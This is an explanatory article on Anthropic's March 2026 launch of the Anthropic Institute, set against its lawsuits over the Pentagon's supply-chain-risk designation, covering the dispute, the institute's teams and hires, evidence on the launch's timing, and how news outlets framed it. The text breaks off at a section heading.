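# The launch of the Anthropic Institute during Anthropic's lawsuits over its Pentagon blacklisting

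## The blacklisting and the lawsuits before 11 March 2026

The Anthropic Institute is a research body inside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic announced it on 11 March 2026 and put Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, in charge. Two days earlier, Anthropic had sued the US government in two courts after the Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, by the Trump administration, the Department of War) labelled it a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Some news outlets treated the institute as a move in that dispute, while others reported the launch without mentioning the dispute.

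The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the events before the launch. In the order, issued in August 2026, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed and ruled for Anthropic. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin's dates are therefore more reliable than her conclusions about anyone's motives.

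### Anthropic and the Pentagon before the dispute

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. Such models are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, carry out tasks largely on their own.

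US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models built for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling, but Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), relying on press reports, described Claude as the only leading model then running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

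Relations with the White House were already poor. During 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the proposal in the *New York Times*. He also criticised the administration's policy on semiconductor exports. Trump's officials resented the company's hiring of several officials who had served under President Biden, and its limits on surveillance put it at odds with federal law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was alleging that Anthropic stoked fear of AI to bend regulation in its own favour. Amodei rejected the administration's claims about the company in a public statement that month. The Pentagon had agreed the July contract despite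 these tensions.

### The two red lines

Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with it. The military's version was looser than the civilian one, permitting uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. These two prohibitions became known as Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

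In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. According to Anthropic, the department then extended the demand beyond GenAI.mil to all its existing and future uses of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up the red lines.

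Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained the company's objections to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance of Americans. His objection to the weapons was mostly about reliability. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them, on a huge scale, into a full picture of anyone's life. Better engineering might eventually remove the objection to weapons, but it would not remove the one to surveillance, which concerns what a democratic government ought to do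 even when the law allows it.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not add its own limits to those in the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, complained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it ever needed an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

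The worry about the phone call is partly justified. A commander who needs a company's permission in the middle of a crisis is in a bad position, even if the company would nearly always agree. Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. But the Pentagon's argument is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic did not contest its right to do that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The lawsuits challenged everything the government did beyond changing suppliers.

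### From contract talks to blacklisting

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services, and gave procurement officials 180 days to do it. The directive applied to every AI supplier and made department policy out of a demand the Pentagon had already made in its negotiations with Anthropic.

Amodei and Michael kept exchanging draft contract language by email. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these exchanges respectful, but the public tone was different. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February, an unnamed Pentagon source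 told the news site Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and declaring it a supply chain risk, and would make the company "pay a price".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reported the threat that evening. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, later gave a detailed account. She is not a neutral source, but the government did not dispute her version. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking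 the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

On 26 February Amodei refused, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, though O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was not walking away from the talks. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had by then made what it called its "best and final" offer.

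At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and cited no statute. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

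The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude that Friday, and the Treasury said on Monday 2 March that it was ending all use of it. The press used "blacklisting" for the whole set of measures, which included a presidential order, a secretary's social media post and, a few days later, formal findings under two procurement laws.

After the announcement, Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March setting out the alleged risk, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Contract talks were continuing, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening Anthropic received Hegseth's notice of designation. Both sides later cited this overlap in court, the government as a sign that it was not punishing speech and Anthropic as a sign that nobody really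 thought the company dangerous.

An internal post by Amodei had also reached the press that day. He had written it within hours of the announcements on 27 February, attacking both OpenAI and the Pentagon. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the post's tone and said Anthropic would go to court. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days.

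### Two designations and whom they bind

Congress wrote the law now known as Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) in 2010 because it was concerned that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, plant unwanted functions in it or otherwise subvert it. To exclude a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He may then keep that supplier out of the department's "covered systems", such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons.

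Hegseth's notice of 4 March came with a second letter, which invoked the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In a note to clients on 10 March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that this letter was broader, covering information technology and telecommunications in general, as well as other products and services with such technology embedded in them. Like the notice, it applied only to the Pentagon's own purchasing.

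The two laws also differ in procedure. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote in an analysis of Hegseth's post that the Section 3252 process runs entirely inside the Pentagon, with no advance notice to the company and, in some cases, no court review. The usual FASCSA process goes through an interagency council and gives the company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Challenges to a FASCSA designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court. No public document from those weeks explains why Hegseth used both laws. Whether or not he intended it, Anthropic had to win two cases to clear its name. No American company is known to have received such a designation before.

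Read literally, Hegseth's post of 27 February would have forced any firm that sold anything to the military to stop dealing with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon and Google, which Anthropic listed as affiliates in its court papers. Neither law supported a ban that broad. That evening, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that he had no legal authority for it and that a designation could cover only the use of Claude on Pentagon contract work. The formal letters matched that narrower view. Mayer Brown, which was advising contractors and not arguing Anthropic's case, also concluded that contractors could keep using Claude and dealing with the company outside their defence work.

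Customers were still uncertain. Hegseth did not withdraw the post when he sent the letters, and Trump's order to the civilian agencies was separate from both designations. The removal order of 5 March applied to all the Pentagon's networks, not just the national security systems that Section 3252 covers. Dozens of companies asked Anthropic how they were affected and, in some cases, whether they could end their contracts.

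### The suits of 9 March

Anthropic filed both cases on Monday 9 March. In San Francisco, it sued 18 federal agencies and the officials in charge of most of them, challenging Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, chiefly as retaliation for its speech. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company wanted a judge to remove the label and make the agencies withdraw their directives. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) opened the other case in the D.C. Circuit, challenging the FASCSA designation. Anthropic filed that petition within five days, and the statute allows 60, as Hickey (2026) noted in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

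In the San Francisco case, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, asked to file a brief on the day the suit began. Microsoft asked to file one in support of Anthropic the next day. Anthropic had requested an emergency order suspending the government's measures, and on 10 March Lin held a video conference with the lawyers and set a hearing on that request for 24 March. When Anthropic announced its institute on 11 March, both suits were two days old and neither court had ruled on the blacklisting.

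## What Anthropic announced

Anthropic (2026) announced the institute on Wednesday 11 March in a short post on its website, *Introducing The Anthropic Institute*. Most of the post is about the new research body. A shorter section at the end is about Public Policy, the team that argues for the company's positions to governments.

### The stated purpose

Anthropic said the institute's goal is to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges of powerful AI while the company builds frontier systems, the most capable of their time. It also promised to work on the risks with outsiders, including workers and industries that AI may displace. It claimed that the institute has a "unique vantage point" because some of the relevant information is available only to the builders of frontier systems.

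In the post, Anthropic asked five questions. The first three were how powerful AI will reshape jobs and economies, what opportunities it will give societies to become more resilient, and what threats it will create or magnify. The fourth was what "values" AI systems express and how society should help companies settle on the right ones. The fifth was who should know if recursive self-improvement begins, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and how to govern the results.

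Anthropic launched the institute when it did because AI was progressing so quickly. The company took two years to release its first commercial model, and only three more to build models that could find severe security flaws in software, do a wide range of real work and begin to speed up AI development. It expected far more dramatic progress in the next two years because its improvements were compounding.

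Anthropic had made similar forecasts well before the blacklisting. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, quoted Clark as saying that the company had consistently told the White House to expect "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027". So Anthropic did not invent the urgency for the launch. But the forecast cannot explain the date, because five years of accelerating progress would have justified opening an institute equally well in January or June.

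The post also linked to a job advertisement for analysts, which described the institute's work in more detail. It grouped the institute's subjects into four areas, including how AI alters attack and defence, "with significant impacts on national security and the balance of power". Sample projects included explaining what automating AI research would mean, and gathering experts to draw up policy options for governments in case rich economies began growing by more than 10% a year.

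In the same advertisement, Anthropic called the institute an "externally-facing function within Anthropic", which is more exact than the "think tank" of some news reports. The company did not announce a separate board or budget for the institute, or a right to publish without the company's consent. In *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, a story for The Verge, Field reported Clark as saying that Anthropic had not reserved a fixed share of computing power for the institute. Apart from what it needs to train its main models, the company divides its computing power week by week according to "what seems most important", and Clark did not expect conflicts.

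Anthropic promised that the institute would report "candidly", and one of the teams merged into it had already published some embarrassing findings. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) profiled that team, Societal Impacts, three months before the launch and noted that its work was subject to the company's approval, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing. Deep Ganguli, who built the team, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI and said that the leadership had always supported him. His team had, for example, published its discovery of a network of spam bots that Anthropic's safety filters had missed.

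### Three teams and about 30 people

The institute brought together three existing Anthropic teams. The best known was the Frontier Red Team, which measures the dangerous capabilities of Anthropic's models. It had about 15 researchers in September 2025, when Goldman described its work on biology, hacking and AI systems that act on their own. The company uses the team's results to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The team also has explicit orders to publicise its findings. Shortly before the launch, it had Claude search the Firefox web browser's code for security flaws and then tested whether the model could exploit them by itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

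Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude and how that use affects them. Its main tool is Clio, which sorts conversations into broad topics so that researchers can see patterns of use while protecting users' privacy. Clio cannot show what people do after they close the chat. Clark told Field that the institute would also interview users on a large scale, with Claude asking the questions. He wanted to know how using AI changes people, including those who come to depend on it emotionally.

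Economic Research tracks how AI affects jobs and the wider economy. It publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude and which tasks they automate with it. The index began as a Societal Impacts project.

Anthropic gave no headcount in the post. The figure of about 30 people comes from Field. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* had the same number, but it listed The Verge among its sources. The Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts had about 24 people between them in late 2025, so most of the 30 were probably Anthropic employees already. The whole company had more than 2,000 people. At its launch the institute was mainly a reorganisation with a few prominent recruits, though Clark expected the staff to double every year. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page still listed each of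 the three teams separately.

Anthropic planned two new lines of work for the institute: forecasting AI progress and studying how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind and a resident fellow at Yale Law School, joined to lead the work on AI and the rule of law.

The other two founding hires were economists. Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could "reshape the very nature of economic activity". He had joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025 (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In July 2026, his business school gave his title as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic (UVA Darden, 2026).

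Zoë Hitzig's task was to connect the economic research to the training and development of Anthropic's models. She had left OpenAI on 9 February, the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her resignation in a *New York Times* essay. Edwards (2026) reported Hitzig's warning that OpenAI risked repeating Facebook's mistakes in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Anthropic wrote only that she had studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI.

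### Research and lobbying in one post

Clark, who had run public policy at Anthropic for more than five years, became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of the institute. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over Public Policy. Heck had worked at the payments company Stripe and, before that, at the White House National Security Council.

According to Anthropic, Public Policy covers subjects on which the company "has defined priorities and perspectives". The post lists model safety and transparency, protection for electricity customers, infrastructure investment, export controls and "democratic leadership in AI". Heck's team advocates positions Anthropic already holds, while Clark's researchers are supposed to investigate open questions and publish their findings.

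Public Policy was also to open Anthropic's first Washington office that spring. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) shows that Clark had told reporters about plans for an official office there six months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) added details missing from Anthropic's post: Heck would report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and the federal affairs team included registered lobbyists from both parties. Axios also reported that Anthropic was tripling the policy team, while Field reported that the team had already tripled during 2025.

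The two halves of this plan were easy to confuse, because Anthropic announced them together and Clark was leaving one to lead the other. The research teams had also worked closely with the policy staff for years. The Frontier Red Team belonged to Clark's policy division, which he described to Goldman as a "very intentional decision". On its research page in November 2025, Anthropic described Societal Impacts as working closely with the policy team. It had advertised for an economist to develop the Economic Index under the title *Economist, Policy*. When Anthropic announced a partnership with University of Chicago economists, it quoted Heck, then its head of policy, programs and partnerships, on the value of the research.

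Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman in 2025 that putting the Frontier Red Team under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. She said it also showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". The new structure partly addresses her point, because the researchers no longer work for the head of lobbying. But officials persuaded by the research may be more willing to listen to Heck's team, whoever the researchers report to. Anthropic still wants the research to reach them. Its *Frontier Red Team* page, under the heading "Bridging research and policy", describes turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

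Some early reports blurred the distinction between the institute and the expansion of Anthropic's Public Policy team. Axios focused on Anthropic's presence in Washington and mentioned registered lobbyists directly after the institute's hires, so a hurried reader could have taken the institute for part of the lobbying operation. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court*, left the institute to the line below. SiliconANGLE distinguished the two, describing the institute as a "business unit" and Public Policy as an existing team that Anthropic was expanding in parallel. That is closest to the post, in which Anthropic assigned the lobbying and the Washington office to Heck's team alone.

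### No mention of the Pentagon

Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon, the supply chain risk designation or the lawsuits in the post. It linked to more than a dozen pages, but none of them were its public statements on the dispute. The closest was Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his January essay on the risks of powerful AI.

The part on Public Policy also omits the dispute, which would have fitted most naturally there. Its list of priorities includes neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, although Anthropic had just gone to court over its red lines on both. When introducing Heck, the company described her earlier jobs but did not mention that she had attended the February meeting with Hegseth.

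Anthropic argued in its suit that allowing the two uses would be "inconsistent with Anthropic's founding purpose and public commitments", in a passage that Michigan Public (2026) quoted on 9 March. Two days later, the company published a post about how it would serve the public, which did not mention the dispute.

The post may omit the Pentagon dispute for several reasons. The institute may have had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted as few public remarks as possible while two cases were pending. Or the company may have hoped that the launch would improve its reputation during the dispute, in which case drawing attention to the connection would have made that less likely. No source settles which explanation is right. The omission is weak evidence for any of them because the post is also bland about other conflicts, such as Hitzig's departure from OpenAI.

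The post is much better evidence about the institute's structure, because Anthropic decides who runs its teams and what they work on, and the University of Virginia has confirmed Korinek's role. It is also good evidence of what the company publicly committed to, which outsiders can compare with what the institute later publishes.

The post cannot establish why Anthropic made those commitments. A company would have written much the same post whether it wanted to inform the public or win over customers or officials, and Anthropic may well have wanted all three. It has been fairly open about mixed motives. Clark told Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that the company saw its spending on safety as a source of profit. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that the company keeps most of its public-benefit work, including safety research, in-house because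 the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". By contrast, Anthropic set up its new fund for large-scale giving as a separate, wholly owned company.

The same caution applies to the government's documents. Hegseth's determination of 3 March proves that he designated Anthropic and records the grounds he gave, but it cannot show whether those were his real reasons.

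## Was the launch planned before the dispute?

The claim that the institute was Anthropic's answer to the blacklisting could mean several things. Anthropic might have thought of the institute because of its dispute with the Pentagon. It might already have had the idea but picked 11 March because of the dispute. Or it might have kept to an existing plan and changed only how it presented the institute. There is fairly good evidence about where the idea came from, but much less about the date and the presentation.

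### What Clark told The Verge

Clark told Field, who was reporting on the launch, that the institute had been in preparation for a while and that he had been thinking about moving into such a role since November 2025. He said he changed jobs largely because of the "pace of AI progress". He also said he had concentrated in 2025 on policy matters, such as the California transparency bill SB 53, rather than on AI research and other subjects he wanted to work on.

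Field also asked about the lawsuit, and Clark replied that AI progress "isn't slowing itself down for external events, and neither are we". He said the dispute had not "directly changed" the planned research agenda, but that it "has affirmed" Anthropic's decision to release more information to the public.

Clark had an obvious reason to give this account, since a research body invented during a fight with the government would look like public relations. He was also rather vague about timing. The only date he gave was November, when he was thinking about his own job, and he did not say when Anthropic decided to merge the three teams. His remark about external events explains why the company did not postpone the launch, but not why it chose that week. Still, he admitted that the dispute had strengthened the company's resolve to publish more, which he would probably have left out if he were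 trying to deny any connection.

The dispute had already begun by November too, at least in private. In its complaint, Anthropic dated the Pentagon's request for "all lawful uses" to talks that began in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) supports that timeline, describing "months of difficult negotiations" by mid-February. Clark was then Anthropic's head of public policy and probably knew about the talks.

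But a difficult contract negotiation is much less serious than a blacklisting. According to the complaint, no government official had raised concerns about supply chain vulnerabilities with Anthropic before the Pentagon's threat in February 2026. If Clark's account is accurate, he was considering the new role about three months before that threat.

Anthropic also does not seem to have been preparing for a break with the Pentagon that autumn, although its relations with the administration were bad. In September, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Two senior officials told Albergotti that its limits on such uses had deepened hostility towards it inside the administration. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published three weeks later, Anthropic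 wanted the government to use its models more widely for national security and had spent months considering how to adjust its policies.

### Records from 2025

Documents from 2025 show that most of the institute's work was under way before the blacklisting. They are better evidence than Clark's recollections because the blacklisting could not have influenced them.

The Economic Index had produced two reports by March 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Clark in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. In June, Anthropic added the Economic Futures Program, which offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on work and productivity. The company also invited policy proposals for meetings in Washington and London, saying that "publishing data alone is not enough". The institute's job advertisement later described similar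 work, including gathering experts to draw up policy options.

The Frontier Red Team was also publishing research for a general audience. In *Project Fetch*, dated 12 November 2025, it split eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two groups and had them program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. On the tasks both groups completed, the group with Claude took about half as long as the other. Anthropic connected the experiment to its monitoring of whether AI could speed up the development of later AI systems, a question that became one of the institute's main subjects.

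The parts of the institute therefore existed before the blacklisting, but this does not show that anyone was planning to combine them, since a company can put existing teams under a new name within days.

The plan for a Washington office is even less useful for dating the institute, because the office belongs to Heck's team. In September 2025, Clark told Axios that Anthropic had outgrown its coworking space in the city and would double its staff there and open an official office in 2026. The people in the new office were to work on product, policy, and trust and safety, and Axios did not mention an institute. The blacklisting could not have been the reason for the office, since Anthropic announced the plan before it happened.

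The best early evidence for the institute's purpose is *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Clark gave in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025. He argued that AI developers should spend less time trying to convince people of their views and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urged the public to demand information from companies like his. People anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those anxious about misaligned AI should force the companies to publish details about misalignment. He also warned that AI systems were starting to help design their successors.

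Five months later, Anthropic gave the institute much the same programme of publishing what it learned and listening to the people affected. Clark had wanted more openness for some time before the speech. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Clark's promise that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI", especially about how fast powerful systems were arriving. On his personal website, Clark says the greatest challenge of the century is making a fast-changing technical world "legible" to large numbers of people.

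However, the October speech was part of a political fight. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes the tensions of late 2025 as peaking over Clark's essay, the published version of the speech. Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October. So Clark's case for telling the public more was controversial in Washington before he began thinking about a new job. But that fight was about AI regulation and whether warnings about AI were sincere, not about what the military could do with Claude.

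The recruitment of the founding staff also suggests that planning began before the blacklisting. The launch on 11 March came only 12 days after Trump's order. Anthropic is very unlikely to have found and recruited three senior researchers in that time, particularly as Korinek had to arrange leave from his university. It is therefore very unlikely that the blacklisting gave Anthropic the idea, though Clark's word is the only evidence that the plan dates back to November.

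### Why 11 March?

Three months after the launch, Clark said in an interview for Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), that he had gone on paternity leave in November 2025 and come back in February. He found that the whole company "felt and worked differently". Anthropic looked at its data and found that its engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The experience inspired the institute's later research on recursive self-improvement.

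Clark's leave could be an ordinary reason for the March launch, although he did not give it as one. He was thinking about the role around the time he went away, and Anthropic had good reason to wait for the institute's head to return before opening it. Anthropic also could not easily have announced Hitzig as a founding member much earlier, because she did not leave OpenAI until 9 February.

This makes a launch in late winter or spring unsurprising, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a day so soon after it sued the government. The timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic received the designation on the evening of 4 March and sued the following Monday, so the Pentagon largely determined when the lawsuits began. If Anthropic had already set a date for the institute's launch, the lawsuits happened to come shortly before it. Anthropic has not published a schedule that would show whether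 it had.

Clark's October speech also contains a possible motive for choosing that moment. He said "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that AI developers should have policy ideas and a system of transparency ready when one came. A founder who believed that might see an advantage in opening an institute while the country was arguing about his company. But he was talking about a crisis arising from public anxiety about AI, which is rather different from a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The speech makes deliberate timing plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

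Anthropic at least chose not to delay the launch. Clark told Field that he had talked to Amodei the week before about being open even when it hurt the company's image. Anthropic received the designation that week, and the two men could have postponed the launch if they had thought the dispute would overshadow it.

### The presentation

Even if Anthropic settled the idea and the date in advance, it could have rewritten the announcement at the last minute. The post does not mention the dispute, which could mean either that Anthropic edited it carefully or that it had finished the text weeks earlier.

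The company's comments to Axios are a little more suggestive of a response to the dispute. Heck said that Anthropic was building a "bipartisan team" because good policy could accelerate American innovation and growth, "not slow it down". That message would have made sense less than two weeks after the president had called the company "radical left", but Anthropic had been courting both parties well before then. The Washington Examiner found that its lobbying spending had grown about sixfold since early 2024, reaching $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, and that it was paying both Republicans and Democrats. Heck was also talking about her policy team, not Clark's researchers.

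In his later interviews, Clark did not present the institute as a response to the Pentagon. In late March, he told Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, that he could not discuss details of the company's talks with the department. He explained the institute by pointing to the makers of social media, who he said had lost the public's trust by promising only benefits. He said the institute aimed to publish "a lot more data" about what the company was seeing, which would help people prepare for change.

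Clark gave almost the same explanation on Odd Lots in June, when the hosts asked whether partisan politics lay behind the repeated singling out of Anthropic. He began by describing the institute and its work on "better data for the world", then said that telling the truth about AI's harms as well as its benefits could set the company apart. When the hosts pressed him on the politics, he said he could not speak for the people involved. By then he was clearly willing to use the institute to answer a question about Anthropic's political troubles, but that does not mean the company designed it for this purpose in March.

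His colleague Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in the same interview that he had joined about a year earlier partly because the company was willing to publish evidence on AI's economic effects. As an Anthropic employee, he is not an independent source, but his account fits the public record of the Economic Index and the grants programme.

Determining whether Anthropic changed the presentation would require an earlier draft of the post or messages from the people who wrote it. The available evidence shows only that Clark linked the institute to the dispute on launch day, when Field asked him about it.

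### Was the public hungry for a debate?

He made the link by saying that recent weeks had revealed the public's "hunger" for a bigger national debate about AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, said in a podcast that the dispute was bringing debates about limits on AI "to center stage". But that is a commentator's impression, and think tanks and journalists may be much more interested in a procurement dispute than most people are.

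Thompson cited a March NBC News survey of Americans, published the week before his interview with Clark, in which AI had a net favourability of minus 20, meaning that negative views exceeded positive ones by 20 percentage points. AI did worse than every politician in the survey and worse than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. People who dislike AI this much may well want a say in how companies and governments use it, but they may also simply want less of it, and the score does not show which. A single survey also cannot show whether the dispute had changed anyone's mind.

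Demand for Anthropic's products was growing fast at the same time. Thompson reported that the company's annual recurring revenue, a yearly figure projected from current sales, rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026. Some customers may have been drawn by the publicity or by sympathy for the company's red lines. But the period includes two months before the blacklisting, and buying Claude for office work is weak evidence that a customer wants a national debate.

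Clark had reached his conclusion before the dispute became public. In the October speech, he said that the conversation about AI was rapidly moving from elites to the public and mentioned polling as a sign of people's anxiety. The events of February and March may have confirmed his view, as he told Field.

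## How news outlets connected the launch to the dispute

Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Pentagon, so each journalist who covered the launch had to decide whether to include the dispute. That decision largely determined how the report presented the launch. Depending on the outlet, readers in the week of 11 March read about a company under attack, a lobbying push before an election, or a research project with no political background.

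### In the headline or the opening

The Verge gave the dispute the most prominence. Field put the "Pentagon blacklist fight" in the headline and began the story with the "weekslong conflict". The headline links the launch to the fight with "amid", which means only that they happened at the same time. Field went slightly further in the story. After reporting Clark's statement that the institute had been in the works for a while, Field began the next sentence with "But" and pointed out that Anthropic had sued the government just days earlier. The "But" casts doubt on Clark's account, though Field offered no evidence against it except the dates.

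Engadget mentioned both the court fight and the new Washington office in its headline and said the announcement came "just a couple of days" after the lawsuit. It added that Anthropic might first have to find a way to be "re-accepted" by the government. Engadget presented the dispute as an obstacle to the company's lobbying and treated the institute as secondary.

CIO, a magazine for corporate technology managers, opened its story *Anthropic announces think tank to examine AI's effect on economy and society* (2026) by describing the company as "fresh from battling" the Department of Defense. It called the timing of the launch "probably coincidental", without explaining why, and said it came at "the perfect moment" to remind the world that Anthropic sees itself as different from its rivals on ethics. The story also grouped the institute with the Claude Constitution, Anthropic's published principles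 for Claude's values and behaviour, as part of a longer effort to let outsiders see how the company works.

CIO then discussed what the dispute meant for business customers. It quoted Andrew Gamino-Cheong, chief technology officer of the AI governance company Trustible, who expected many startups to hesitate before working with the federal government and thought Anthropic's focus on ethics might appeal to private companies. He has a commercial interest in businesses caring about AI governance, and the quotes were all about the designation or Anthropic's models, not the institute.

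Some Indian outlets also led with the dispute. Inshorts, an app that condenses news into a few sentences, carried an item by Agarwal (2026), *Anthropic launches 'Anthropic Institute' to study AI risks amid Pentagon dispute*. The news aggregator Ground News listed India Today's headline as *Anthropic opens AI institute after Pentagon ban*. The order of events is correct, but readers can easily take "after" to mean "because of". India Today's summary of the story covered only the research and Anthropic's forecast of major breakthroughs within two years.

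Some writers who mentioned the dispute gave only Anthropic's version of what it was about. Agarwal stated as fact that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. CIO blamed the ban on Anthropic's "refusal to back down on AI ethics". *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), published by the Oregon public broadcaster OPB two days before the launch, reported that Pentagon officials rejected that description and said the fight was over whether a private company could dictate military uses of technology. Field, by contrast, attributed the claim about the red lines to Anthropic's lawsuit.

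### At the end, in a link or nowhere

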